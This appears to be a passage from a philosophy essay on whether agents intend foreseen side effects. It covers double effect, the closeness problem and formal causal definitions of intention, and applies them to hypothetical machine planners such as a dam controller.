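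Paul's gardeners show that a predicted harm can be part of practical reasoning, but it can be there as an objection that the person overrides. When a judge grants bail despite a risk that the defendant will flee, the risk is part of her reasoning, but it would be odd to say that she has resolved to bring about the defendant's escape.

### Does deciding on something mean intending it?

Decision-Intention has wide support among philosophers, many of whom think that deciding to do something just *is* forming an intention to do it. Peet adds that intention seems to relate to the question of what to do as belief relates to the question of what is true. If you have settled the question of whether to sell your car in favour of selling, you intend to sell it. It is hard even to understand a request to decide to sell the car without intending to sell it.

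Ordinary speakers don't always agree with the philosophers here. In *Can One Decide to Do Something Without Forming an Intention to Do It?*, McGuire described a case in which the chairman of a company approves a new programme that will raise both profits and carbon dioxide emissions. He cares about the company's environmental reputation and doesn't want the extra emissions, but after thinking it over he goes ahead. People tended to agree that he had decided on this side effect but disagree that he had intended it.

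In *Deciding Without Intending*, Nolte, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and then varied it. In one version, 209 people rated both statements on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Among those who saw the "decided" statement first, the average rating was 5.87 for "decided" and 3.63 for "intended". The gap was smaller but still clear when the "intended" statement came first. In a larger experiment, 261 people each read one of five other stories. In one story, a man takes the scenic road to see a sunset, knowing it will make him late for a work dinner. Across the five stories, 73.2% said the person had decided on the side effect and 47.5% said he had intended it.

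The result depends a good deal on how the researchers asked the question. They had 104 people choose between saying that the chairman decided to cause environmental damage and that he decided to start the programme *knowing* that it would cause damage. Only 12 chose the first description. In a parallel choice about what he intended, 7 chose the first. Perhaps many people who say that the chairman "decided" to raise emissions mean only that he made a decision and should answer for its consequences. Nolte and colleagues still conclude that "deciding" and "intending" are not synonyms.

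These answers do little to support the package argument, whichever way they are interpreted. If people really think that the chairman decided to raise emissions but didn't intend to, they reject Decision-Intention. If on reflection they think he only decided to start the programme, they reject Holistic Decision. But nearly half of the people in the five-story experiment were willing to say that the side effect was intended, so the answers don't show that common usage is firmly against the conclusion. A philosopher who defends Decision-Intention as a claim about rational agents can also say that ordinary speakers use "decide" loosely.

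### Keeping the deaths out of the decision

The most direct reply is to deny that Ben decides to kill the family. Rozeboom discusses two philosophers who take this line.

Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), argues that decisions should be as simple as possible. In the simplest case, a person decides on an end and some means to it. If she notices a side effect, she can keep track of it in her beliefs, and including it in her decision too would waste mental effort. On this view, Ben decides to pump in order to get paid, and he believes that the family will die.

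Rozeboom objects that we want more from a decision than economy. The father's decision to go to the interview is economical, and he has an accurate belief about what will happen to his child, but the decision doesn't settle what he was deliberating about.

Stewart Goetz, in a 1995 paper, says that a decision includes only those features of an action that the agent sees as reasons for it, since only these can explain why he decided as he did. On this view, the family's deaths are not part of Ben's decision, because they are not among his reasons for pumping. Rozeboom replies that a decision is a response to everything the agent considered, including the reasons against the action.

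I find this reply less convincing against Goetz than against Harman. A decision can reflect the reasons against an action without including them in its content, just as a jury's verdict can reflect evidence for the defence without mentioning it. Rozeboom's point about settling doesn't seem to help here because, as we saw, it supports only the claim that Ben is willing to accept the drawbacks, which Goetz can grant.

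Goetz's principle has trouble with side effects the agent welcomes. Suppose Ben had found that the gas would also kill the termites in the walls, and had counted this as a small point in favour of pumping. Under Goetz's principle, his decision may then include killing the termites, even though he is pumping for the money and would pump just as hard if there were none. Rozeboom accepts that decisions include good side effects like this one, but denies that intentions must include them too.

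### Leaving the deaths in the decision but not the intention

Bratman, as both Rozeboom and Peet read him, holds that Ben chooses the whole scenario, including the deaths, but may have standing policies that keep him from intending parts of it. If Ben has a policy against killing innocent people, an intention to kill the family would conflict with it. The policy therefore filters out the deaths, and Ben intends the pumping and the money.

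Peet doubts that the filter works even for Ben. A person with a policy of wearing a seat belt can go without one in special circumstances and still have the policy, and for three million dollars, Ben may be making an exception to his policy against killing. Or, if he really does have that policy and knowingly chooses a plan in which he kills, he looks inconsistent, and it isn't clear that leaving the killing out of his intention makes him less so.

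Rozeboom's objection is about people who have no such policy. Nothing then limits their intention to part of the scenario, and since they encounter the scenario as a whole, picking out a part would take extra effort. On this view, a Ben with scruples would not intend to kill the family, but a Ben without scruples, who pumps for the same money and doesn't care about the people inside, would. This is strange because the second Ben, though worse, doesn't seem to be after anything that the first isn't.

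Rozeboom agrees with Bratman that Decision-Intention is false, and tries to explain why our intentions only partly match our decisions. His explanation starts with how we deliberate before deciding. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to ask her supervisor for the Fourth of July off so that she can watch her son march in a parade. Rozeboom thinks she can't deliberate about this without giving the request some end, since many of the reasons for an action come from the end it would serve. Her end is to see the parade. She may also notice that the request would distract the supervisor from her colleagues' poor work, and may even be glad of that, without making it her end in asking.

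Since she could believe in the distraction and want it too, giving an action an end must involve something more than believing and wanting. Rozeboom says that it involves a *qualified intention*, an intention with a condition built into it:

to [ask for the day off in order to watch the parade, provided that I decide to ask].

When she decides to ask, she knows that the condition now holds, and she intends to ask for the day off in order to watch the parade. The distraction wasn't part of her qualified intention, so it doesn't become part of her final one. Her *decision*, however, covers everything important that she took into account. Similarly, Ben considers pumping in order to get paid, and when he decides to go on, he intends just that, so the deaths are part of his decision but not his intention.

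Rozeboom, like Harman, appeals to economy to explain why side effects stay out of the qualified intention. If the woman intended the distraction, she would have to watch for any further steps needed to bring it about. Just believing that it will happen takes less effort.

Peet doubts that accepting a side effect is any less demanding than intending it, at least when the intention would add few new tasks. He also objects that practical reasoning concludes in intentions, and calls the denial of this "a bitter pill to swallow". Rozeboom has an answer to this second objection. He says that intentions are conclusions in the sense that deliberation produces them, but that decisions, not intentions, close the question. It is difficult to say whether decisions and intentions really do different things or are the same state under two names, and Decision-Intention looks plausible largely because we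 so rarely notice any gap between them.

### Intending one thing rather than another

Peet keeps both premises by revising the usual account of intention. We usually think of intending as a relation between a person and an action. Peet thinks it also involves an alternative, so that a person intends to do one thing *rather than* another. On his view, Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he does not intend to kill them rather than let them live.

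This may sound like a trick with words, but there is a real difference in Ben's attitudes behind it. Using ">" to mean "ranks above", Ben's ranking of three possible outcomes is

(paid, family lives) > (paid, family dies) > (unpaid, family lives).

The outcome he ranks highest isn't available, and of the two that remain, he picks the one in which the family dies. With the money held fixed, he prefers that they live, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers their deaths in general. A man who wanted the family dead would rank (paid, family dies) above (paid, family lives).

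Peet compares this with partly answering a question of fact. The comedian Will Ferrell was known for impersonating George Bush. You might be able to tell that a man on television is Bush rather than Janet Jackson, but not whether he is Bush or Ferrell. Ben has likewise only partly answered the question of whether to kill the family, because he has settled it only relative to the option of stopping.

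On this account, the premises of the package argument are true if we read them with the right qualification. Having considered the deaths, Ben decides to kill the family rather than stop, and so he intends to kill them rather than stop. Peet thinks that when we say without qualification that someone intends to do something, we normally mean that he intends to do it rather than *not* do it. Ben has no such intention, so "Ben intends to kill the family" is false as we would ordinarily understand it.

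Contrastive intentions also help with Bratman's example of a man who plays two video games at once and tries to hit the target in each, knowing that he can hit only one. He can intend to hit the first rather than neither, and the second rather than neither, without the two intentions conflicting. Peet did not design contrastive intentions only to deal with side effects, so they are harder to dismiss as a way to avoid one awkward conclusion.

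The main worry is whether merely contrastive intentions are really intentions. Peet concedes that such an intention doesn't generally lead a person to try to bring the result about or to rule out plans that conflict with it. But he argues that it still gives Ben a practical problem. Most people find it very hard to kill a family, so Ben has to find a way to get through it, such as looking away, shutting out the screams, or picturing his life with the money. To show that this problem doesn't come only from Ben's belief that the family will die, Peet changes the case so that Ben expects them to smell the gas and escape, but resolves to go on pumping if they don't. Ben then has to steel himself even though he doesn't believe they will die.

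A critic could say that in this version Ben needs a resolution to keep pumping even if the family dies, which is an intention about pumping. I don't see why we must add an intention about killing. Peet says that very little of substance depends on what we call this state, and he would let us use another name if we admit that the two premises are only close to the truth. Either way, the package argument no longer shows that Ben is aiming at the deaths.

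### What near-perfect foresight adds

An agent with near-perfect foresight chooses an enormous package, so even without Sidgwick's definition, the argument might seem to show that the agent intends nearly everything it causes.

That doesn't follow, because Holistic Decision applies only to results the agent seriously considers. If the marathon runner with perfect foresight predicts that he will startle a pigeon but gives it no thought in deciding whether to run, the package argument doesn't show that he intends to startle it. Sidgwick's definition counts startling the pigeon as intended, so even if the argument succeeds, it supports a narrower view than Sidgwick's. Requiring a rational agent to deliberate about every side effect that might matter could close the gap, but it would keep anyone with human powers deliberating forever. Rozeboom, who says that Harman built such a requirement into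 his statement of the holistic principle, rejects it, as does Bratman.

Foresight also affects what the package contains. If the dam controller opens the gate when it gives the flood a probability of 0.1, it chooses a package that contains a one-in-ten risk of a flood, whereas at a probability of 1 the package contains the flood itself. A defender of the package argument can therefore say that certainty matters, because it turns a decision to run a risk into a decision to cause a harm. But the controller weighs the flood in both cases, and if weighing a harm and going ahead amounts only to tolerating it, then making the harm more probable means the controller tolerates more, not that it intends the harm.

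### An agent with no limit on attention

The argument doesn't apply to the runner because he has more important things to think about than pigeons. An agent that never had to save attention might instead describe the complete outcome of every action open to it, including what happens to each pigeon, rank these outcomes, and take the action whose outcome ranks highest. It couldn't commit the error of Divide and Ignore, because it would consider each cost only as part of a whole outcome.

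The startled pigeon appears in the description of the outcome, but if the agent would rank that outcome the same with the pigeon undisturbed, the pigeon makes no difference to what the agent does. Rozeboom's reason for including costs in a decision doesn't apply either, since the agent was never reluctant to startle pigeons. So it is more reasonable to say that the agent has weighed only what affects its ranking than to say that it has seriously considered the pigeon. For the dam controller, what affects the ranking includes the flooded homes.

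So the package argument still threatens to show that such an agent intends every harm it counts against its own plan. Several of the replies are no use here. Harman's depends on the cost of mental effort, and this agent has effort to spare. Bratman's depends on policies that can block part of a chosen scenario, and an agent that does nothing except rank outcomes has no policies apart from its ranking. (Its designers could give it some, but what it intended would then depend on which rules they happened to add.)

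Rozeboom's reply fails as he states it, because he too keeps side effects out of our intentions in order to save effort, but it may be possible to repair it. He explains the effort by saying that a person who intended a side effect would have to be ready to take further steps to bring it about. This is a difference in what the agent would do, and it remains even if planning those steps takes no effort. A controller with unlimited attention could easily work out how to make sure that the homes flood, but if it counts flooded homes as a loss, it has no reason to carry out such a plan.

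Peet's reply works better because it only requires the controller to rank the outcomes. The controller ranks power with dry homes first, power with a flood second, and no power with dry homes third. So it intends to flood the homes rather than leave the turbines idle, but it does not intend to flood them rather than keep them dry. Goetz's principle also applies without appealing to limited attention, because the flood counts against opening the gate and so is not part of the case for opening it.

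Both replies work less well for results that the agent likes. Suppose the released water also refills a marsh, and the controller values a full marsh slightly, but far too little to open the gate for that alone. Refilling the marsh counts in favour of opening the gate, so under Goetz's principle it can enter into the decision. The controller also ranks power with a full marsh above power with a dry one. Peet says that intentions are commitments and only resemble preferences in their structure, but if an agent's only commitments are its rankings, it is hard to see why this preference would not count as an intention. Rozeboom's woman could welcome her supervisor's distraction without intending it because she had already given her request a different end. It is not clear that an agent that only ranks complete outcomes has given its action any end. To say whether the marsh is a goal or a welcome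 extra, we would have to find out for what purpose the controller opens the gate.

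## How do reasons separate means from side effects?

The dam controller's ranking of outcomes favors both the power and the refilled marsh, so it doesn't show which of them the controller opens the gate for. On a reasons account, what the controller intends depends on which one that is. Anscombe would find out by asking the agent, and Bratman by looking at what the agent does, or would do, to secure the result.

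### Asking why

In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien quotes Anscombe's statement that the relevant sense of "Why?" is the one in which a positive answer "gives a reason for acting". Some true answers don't give one. In one of Anscombe's examples, someone explains that he knocked a cup off the table because he was startled. Being startled made him do it, but it wasn't something he was trying to achieve.

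To find out which results an agent intends, we can start with something it is plainly doing on purpose and keep asking why. Terror Bomber is dropping bombs to kill the children, he wants to kill them to terrorize the population, and he wants to do that to weaken Enemy. Strategic Bomber is dropping bombs to destroy the plant, and he wants to destroy it to weaken Enemy. He never mentions the children in his answers. Thompson's encyclopedia entry on Anscombe points out that the answers reverse the order of the agent's reasoning from end to means. Terror Bomber began with victory and worked back to the bombs, so his answers begin with the bombs and end with victory. A result appears in his answers because it was part of his plan.

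We can ask the same question about the dam controller's plan, even if the controller can't talk. The first controller opens the gate to drive the turbines, which it does to generate power. The second opens the gate to flood the homes so that the residents will leave.

If we ask Strategic Bomber why he is killing the children, he can't reply that he didn't know he was killing them, and answering "to win the war" would suggest that their deaths will help. A truthful answer is that he isn't killing them *for* anything, and that they will die because they are next to the plant.

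Certainty doesn't change these answers. Suppose a student says, "I'm going to fail this exam." She can support this as a prediction by giving evidence, such as not having opened the textbook, or as a plan by giving a reason for failing, perhaps that she wants to be expelled. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* considers this a genuine difference, though it notes that Anscombe doesn't press it very far at that stage of her book. When the probability of a flood rises from 0.1 to 1, the first controller gets much better evidence that the homes will flood, but this doesn't give it a reason to open the gate and, if anything, gives it a stronger reason to leave the gate shut.

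An agent's answers can be dishonest or confused, however, and Bratman's approach relies less on what the agent says.

### What an intention makes an agent do

Bratman describes three roles that an intention plays. Once Terror Bomber intends to kill the children, he has to work out how, for instance by finding out when the school is full. His intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. In Bratman's example, Terror Bomber considers a troop movement that would have military advantages, but gives up the idea when he realizes that it would alarm Enemy into evacuating the children. Finally, his intention guides his efforts, so he corrects his aim if the wind is about to carry the bombs away from the school.

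Strategic Bomber doesn't have to work out how to kill the children. If a troop movement would cause Enemy to evacuate them but leave the plant in place, he has no reason to reject that movement. If his bombs seem likely to miss the school but hit the plant, he has no reason to correct his aim.

At a flood probability of 1, the first dam controller still doesn't look for a way to flood the homes. It does have to plan around the flood, but so would any agent that expected one, because believing the homes will flood rules out plans that depend on their staying dry. An intention to flood them would also rule out plans that keep them dry, so only the second controller would have to reject using a relief channel to carry the water around them with no loss of power.

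The controllers also differ in what they would adjust. If the river were lower than forecast and the water stopped short of the homes, the first controller would leave the gate as it was, and the second would open it wider.

All three roles depend on what an agent would do if the flood were in doubt. Removing the doubt doesn't commit the first controller to flooding, but it makes the difference between the controllers harder to see. An agent that predicts everything correctly never has to correct its plan, so the two controllers might open the same gate by the same amount and then do nothing more. To tell them apart, we would have to look at how each compared its possible plans, or at what each would have done given a different forecast.

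An agent can also intend a result that it thinks very unlikely. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, imagines an heir who sends a wealthy uncle out in a storm to roll up the car windows, when the chance that lightning will strike the uncle is about one in a million. In one version, the heir ignores this risk as negligible. In the other, the heir wants the inheritance and sends the uncle out because of the risk, hoping he will be struck. Lightning kills the uncle in both versions, but only the second heir intended his death.

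Bratman's roles also help with the marsh. If the marsh looked like staying dry, a controller that valued a full marsh would let out a little more water, as long as doing so had almost no downside. This controller can reasonably be said to intend to fill the marsh, though only as a minor aim that it would easily give up. *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* (Delaney, 2006) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. A university department chairman promotes a brilliant colleague to make that colleague happier and more likely to stay. He expects the promotion to make a second, merely competent colleague so despondent that he leaves the profession, which will please the first colleague even more. As Bennett interprets double effect, the promotion may be all right only if this second benefit is not part of the chairman's motive. We could test this by seeing what the chairman does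 if the second colleague decides to stay. If driving him out was part of the aim, the chairman has a reason to try another way of doing it.

### Can the same beliefs lead to different intentions?

If the two bombers share the same beliefs, it is hard to see how their intentions could differ. In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci compares them to Buridan's ass, which has no reason to prefer either of two piles of hay. Each bomber thinks killing the children and destroying the plant would both weaken Enemy, and knows he can't do one without the other.

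An example from White's *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* suggests an answer. White could spend the afternoon visiting a friend to the north, which requires crossing the river, or seeing a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both are worth doing, but crossing the river is pointless unless he does it in order to visit his friend. White concludes that a reason to take a means is a reason to take it *for the sake of* the end. Two people with the same beliefs and tastes could choose different plans for the afternoon, and then it would make sense for only one of them to cross the river. The bombers can differ in the same way. Their difference is hidden because both plans involve dropping the same bombs, but they would act differently if the school were moved.

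Di Nucci also cites Bratman's remark that the two bombers may differ only in the options they have. Strategic Bomber might be just as willing to bomb the school if that were his only way to weaken Enemy. So an agent that causes a harm as a side effect might still be willing to use the same harm as a means. The first dam controller doesn't flood homes to get power, but its ranking of outcomes might favour doing so if there were no other way.

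A harder version of the puzzle has only one bomber. She knows that her bomb will destroy a munitions factory and kill twenty civilians inside it, and that either result alone would end the war. She values the two results equally, reasons without error and drops the bomb. If she intended only one of the results, what could make that true, given that her beliefs and desires applied equally to both?

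One account uses know-how to separate means from side effects, without saying that people act *for* reasons. A person often knows how to do one thing by doing another. When she uses that knowledge, the smaller action becomes part of the larger one, as examining an apple is part of eating it if she is checking that it is good to eat. On this account, the larger action *is* the reason for the steps within it, so destroying the factory can be the bomber's reason for pressing the trigger. She knows that pressing the trigger is a way to destroy the factory and also a way to kill the civilians, and she intends whichever result she was using her know-how to produce.

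This account deals well with accidents. Suppose the bomber's commitment to destroying the factory makes her so nervous that her muscles tense and set off the bomb. Her commitment caused the destruction, but she didn't destroy the factory intentionally, because the spasm wasn't an exercise of know-how. Bratman's three roles don't explain this unless we add a condition on how the intention must lead to the result.

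The account is less helpful with the bomber's two results. She presses the trigger once and has both kinds of know-how, so we still need to explain why pressing it exercises only one of them. On this account, know-how makes success no accident, and the unintended deaths are unavoidable but accidental. "Accidental" is a strange word for deaths that she was certain would follow and knew how to cause. We could say that she would have corrected her aim to avoid missing the factory but not to avoid missing the civilians, which is just Bratman's third role again.

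On both approaches, however, a controller that is sure opening the gate will flood the homes may know how to flood them, but it doesn't follow that it is using that knowledge when it opens the gate for power.

### The man in the cave mouth

The *closeness problem* is the difficulty of saying when a harm is so closely tied to a means that anyone who intends the means also intends the harm. It casts doubt even on the verdict that Terror Bomber intends to kill the children, which has seemed easy so far because killing them is part of his plan.

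Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote a story by Philippa Foot. A party of cave explorers lets a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the mouth of the cave. Flood water is rising behind them, and they will drown unless they blast him out with a stick of dynamite. Afterward, they might say that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thinks that people who believe in double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would find it hard to say where to draw the line.

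The excuse is ridiculous, yet the tests we have been using seem to support it. The explorers light the fuse to clear the opening, and they clear the opening to escape. Neither reason includes the man's death. They don't have to work out how to kill him, and if he somehow survived the blast, they would be delighted and would try to save him.

Bennett says much the same about Terror Bomber. To frighten the enemy into surrendering, the bomber needs the civilians to look dead until the war ends. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well. So perhaps he intends only that they *seem* dead, and their actual deaths are a side effect.

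Delaney has a good reply to this. The bomber needs some way to make the civilians look dead. He could have tried holograms or mind-altering drugs, but he chose to kill them. Even if the appearance of death is what frightens the enemy, he produces that appearance by killing them, so killing is still one of his means.

McMahan points out that this reply creates a problem in cases of self-defense. Suppose the only way to stop a murderous attacker is to use a flame-thrower at close range, which will certainly kill him. Followers of Aquinas say the defender can intend to incapacitate the attacker without intending to kill him, and McMahan finds this quite plausible. But if killing is the bomber's means of making people look dead, it may also be the defender's means of incapacitating the attacker.

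The reply does not apply to a case that Delaney takes from the philosopher Mark Johnston. An enemy is inside an impregnable fortress, where its only information comes from screens that show whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. It will surrender if it sees that they have, so the other side detonates the weapons. Bennett's bomber used the deaths to create an appearance of death, but in Johnston's case the explosions change what the screens show, and the deaths contribute nothing to that.

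### Why a precise predictor makes this worse

McMahan calls the idea behind these excuses the *narrow conception* of an intended means. On this conception, an agent may intend as a means only what it believes is minimally necessary for its end. He thinks this makes the doctrine of double effect "limitlessly permissive", because an end very rarely requires, strictly speaking, that somebody be dead or suffer.

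We can put the point in terms of probability. Let *H* be a harm, *F* a narrower result that comes with it, and *G* the agent's goal. The harm makes no further contribution to the goal if

P(*G* | *F* and *H*) = P(*G* | *F* and not *H*)

In Bennett's bomber case, *F* is the civilians' lying still and looking dead, *H* is their being dead, and *G* is the enemy's surrender. Given that the civilians look dead, the enemy is just as likely to surrender whether or not the civilians are dead. So on the narrow conception, the bomber can describe his means as *F* and leave out *H*.

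Human beings don't usually plan in such detail. A bomber thinks about hitting a school, and he may not know how to separate the deaths from whatever about them would frighten a government. A planner with near-perfect foresight could make that kind of separation at every step. Suppose the second dam controller works out that the residents will leave once an inspector declares their homes unsafe, and that the inspector will do this if water reaches the electrical sockets. It can then claim that wetting the sockets is its means, and that the ruined furniture and any drownings are side effects. Even making the residents homeless isn't strictly necessary, since the operators only want them to be somewhere else.

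The planner doesn't have to describe its means so narrowly. But if its intentions depend on how it describes its means, two controllers could behave identically in every situation and still intend different things because one records "flooded homes" and the other records the height of the water. The designers could then turn an intended harm into a side effect by changing the planner's vocabulary.

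### Is the means the same thing as the harm?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution to the closeness problem has emerged. One attempted solution is to treat the narrow result and the harm as the same event under two descriptions. For example, making the civilians look dead may, in the bomber's circumstances, be the same event as killing them.

McMahan replies that a person can intend an event under one description without intending it under another. A bomber may intend to bomb some civilians without intending to bomb his cousins, because he doesn't know that his cousins are among them. This is true, but the example depends on the bomber's ignorance, and an agent with near-perfect foresight would know who was there. Delaney gives an example without ignorance, in which someone who knows that David Banner is the Hulk can't kill Banner and call the Hulk's death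 a side effect.

So identity sometimes gives a firm answer, but it covers too few cases. An explosion that throws a man out of a cave is not the same event as his death, which might come a few seconds later. We could say instead that blowing him to pieces *constitutes* killing him rather than causes his death. Delaney doubts that this helps, because metaphysicians have notoriously struggled to say when one state of affairs constitutes another. He thinks that whether we call the link between the explosion and the death causal or constitutive is a matter of stipulation.

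Bennett, who calls this the "tight-binding" problem, eventually offered a looser test. A harm is too close to the means to count as a side effect if an ordinary person would find it inconceivable to have one without the other. We can imagine bombs that hit a factory and spare the houses around it, but we have no idea how anyone could put a man back together from small pieces. The test therefore gives the right result in the cave case, where the man's death is not a side effect of blowing him up. But a machine planner would need a record of what ordinary people find inconceivable, and that changes with technology.

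A defender of the reasons account can't replace conceivability with the probability of the harm given the means as a measure of closeness, even though a machine could calculate that probability. If a harm were close whenever P(*H* | *F*) is nearly 1, the harms in both Strategic Bomber and the first dam case would be intended. Delaney stipulates that Strategic Bomber has almost no chance of destroying his target without killing civilians, and the first dam controller is certain that the water will flood the homes. This measure would therefore bring back the broad definition of intention for everything that follows from a means.

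### Quinn and the use of victims

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, asks whether the agent intends to affect the victim, rather than whether it intends the harm. He calls agency "direct" when the agent deliberately involves people in something that serves its purpose and harms them. Agency is "indirect" when the agent doesn't intend to involve the victims for its purpose, or when the involvement it intends doesn't contribute to their harm. Quinn thinks direct agency needs a stronger justification because it treats the victims as if they were available for the agent's purposes.

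This handles the case of Bennett's bomber without our having to decide whether he intends the civilians' deaths, because he certainly intends his bombs to hit them. The explorers likewise intend the blast to hit the man in the opening. Strategic Bomber, by contrast, does not use the children to achieve his aim. Unlike the first dam controller, the second needs to do something to the residents, however narrowly it describes its means.

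Several objections to Quinn rely on cases of bad luck. Fischer and colleagues imagine that Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library and would feel awkward if Sam were there. He sends Sam to a coffeehouse with a made-up story about some music, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack meets Quinn's conditions for direct agency because he deliberately involved Sam in his plan and Sam died as a result, but the worst he aimed at was a wasted trip.

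Quinn could reply that Sam's harm must come from exactly the aspect of the plan that helps Jack. Jack needed Sam to be out of the library, and being out of the library didn't hurt Sam. But Fischer and colleagues point out that the same reply would help Terror Bomber, who needs the civilians only to look dead, so the closeness problem returns.

A different reply is available if the agent has near-perfect foresight. If Jack had known that Sam would be killed, it would no longer seem unfair to say that he used Sam in a way that led to his death. The first heir in McMahan's story raises the same difficulty for Quinn, because the heir uses the uncle to roll up the windows but never expects lightning. We can avoid both difficulties by limiting direct agency to harms that the agent foresees. This limit would excuse many people for harms they failed to predict, but it would hardly ever excuse a near-perfect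 predictor.

McMahan has other objections that don't depend on luck. Summoning someone for jury duty deliberately involves her in something that the sender knows will restrict her liberty. Quinn tries to exclude such cases by applying his principle only where the act would violate a right whatever the agent's intentions were. McMahan replies with a passer-by who finds an accident victim who will die within a day unless he gets first aid in the next five minutes. She is willing to help despite a small risk of infection, until she sees his organ donor's card and thinks of two friends who need transplants. She calls an ambulance instead, so that he will live just long enough for doctors to use his organs. If the victim had no right to her help, her choice isn't specially wrong under Quinn's restricted principle, even though she is clearly using him.

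Quinn's proposal also only partly answers the original question. Delaney thinks Quinn has essentially given up the traditional doctrine. If the second controller needs only wet sockets, Quinn can say that it uses the residents in a way that harms them, but not that it intends to harm them.

### Delaney's defence of closeness

Delaney would rather keep closeness and admit that it is vague. He says some effects are so tightly linked to a means that we can't call the means intended and the effect only foreseen. He suggests that the explorers either have a single complex intention, to [blow the man to bits and kill him], or have two separate intentions, and no rational person could have the first without the second. Both versions apply only to costs that are too close to the means, whereas the package argument makes an agent intend every important cost that it considers.

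Both versions are awkward, as Delaney admits. The first makes the killing part of the means even though it is useless, while the second, which he prefers, makes it an end that nobody wants. He defends the second version by saying that people can intend things they don't want. Someone can intend to go to the dentist without wanting to, but they go for the sake of their teeth. It is harder to see how the explorers could adopt the man's death as an end when they would be glad to see him survive.

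Delaney also thinks an agent can intend a harm by *targeting* its victims. Suppose a pilot can find a hidden munitions store only by tracking the civilians near it, so he aims his bombs at them. Delaney thinks the pilot intends to kill them, even if their deaths are no more likely than in ordinary strategic bombing. He compares the pilot to fishermen who find tuna by looking for the dolphins above them and then throw their nets over both. Delaney says reasonable people can disagree about whether the fishermen intend to harm the dolphins.

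A machine could not apply this standard by itself, because each new case requires judgement, and judgements may differ about the dam. One engineer may see releasing thousands of tonnes of water above a village as very close to flooding it, while another thinks first of the turbines. People may also decide whether an act was wrong and then adjust their view of how close the harm was. Delaney calls this "backsolving" and wants to avoid it, but it is hard to see what would prevent it when closeness is partly a matter of how things feel.

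### A usable line for a machine planner

Quinn's idea is the easiest of these to apply to a machine, especially when combined with what was right about the appeal to identity. For any plan, the designers can ask whether it requires doing something to a person, and whether the planner predicts that this will harm the person. Describing the man in the cave as a 110-kilogram obstruction doesn't change the answer to the first question, because the planner's own model identifies the obstruction as a man. Near-perfect foresight makes the second question easier to answer, even though it made the closeness problem worse.

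These questions separate the two dam controllers. The first controller's plan requires only water and turbines. The second's requires driving out the residents, which the controller predicts will harm them. The questions would also pick out many acceptable acts, such as jury summonses and surgery. This is less of a problem because Quinn holds that direct agency needs a stronger justification, not that it is always wrong. Without his restriction about rights, the questions would pick out even more cases, but these would include McMahan's passer-by.

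A test based on the agent's reasons could classify the civilian deaths caused by Johnston's bombers as a side effect. Their plan needs explosions over places that the screens show as civilian targets, and it would work just as well if those places were secretly empty. Delaney mentions a principle, suggested to him by Gilbert Harman, that would treat those deaths as intended. If an agent does something to make it appear that *P*, and foresees that this will make *P* true, we should treat it as intending *P*. The bombers want it to appear that civilians are dead, and they know that their bombs will kill civilians. The first dam controller isn't trying to make anything appear to anyone, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

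Delaney rejects the principle because it changes what "intend" means to give the doctrine of double effect the answers its supporters want. That is a good objection if we are trying to say what intention is, but it matters less to an engineer deciding which plans a person should check before the machine carries them out.

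## Does an expected-utility maximizer intend everything it predicts?

An expected-utility maximizer scores whole outcomes, so it seems to have no place for intentions. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows Bratman in defining an intention as a choice with commitment, and a maximizer that only ranks outcomes may have no separate state of that kind. Someone could conclude that it intends nothing, or that it intends the whole outcome because that is what it scored.

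Some logics of intention support the second conclusion. They let us swap one proposition for another whenever the agent believes that the two are either both true or both false. Suppose the dam controller is certain that the turbines will run if and only if the homes flood. If it intends the turbines to run, such a logic implies that it also intends the homes to flood, even if the flooding is only a side effect. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) rejects this rule as too strong, because agents do not intend all the side effects they foresee, and develops a logic meant to avoid the problem. Researchers have not agreed on an alternative. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, cites a well-known textbook by Shoham and Leyton-Brown that calls the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell".

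Another approach needs no separate state. We can identify which parts of an outcome gave the agent its reason for acting by considering what it would choose if it could have those parts anyway. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, deny that we can always infer an agent's intentions from its utilities. They imagine two self-driving systems with the same utilities, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. If each has to hit either a person or a dog, both may hit the dog, but only one intends to kill dogs. The example is hard to accept as described, because a system that likes killing dogs would surely give a dead dog a higher utility than a system that doesn't would.

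Their other example is better. Most people would get high utility from winning a million dollars, but few intend to, because they think it is out of reach. Utilities alone are therefore not enough to determine what an agent intends. But an expected-utility maximizer also has beliefs about what its actions cause, and the main formal definitions of intention use both utilities and beliefs.

### The trolley and the loop

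*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention using a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. We can replace a variable's equation with a value we choose and work out what else would change. Roughly, an agent intends to affect a variable if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that variable.

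They test this on a familiar case. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. If she pulls the lever, she intends to save the five but not to kill the man, because she would have pulled it even if he were going to survive.

To state the definition more exactly, let *a* be the agent's action, *a′* an alternative, and *Y* a set of variables. The agent intends to affect everything in *Y* if

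EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *Y* set to the values it would have under *a*)

and no smaller part of *Y* would satisfy the inequality. Once *Y* has the values that *a* would give it, the agent has no further motive for choosing *a*.

The definition uses sets because an agent can have more than one reason to act. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he gains 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He loses his motive only if both are going to die anyway, so he intends both deaths. If he gained utility only from Rufus's death, that death being certain anyway would be enough to remove his motive, and the rule against unnecessary members would exclude Sibella's death from the set.

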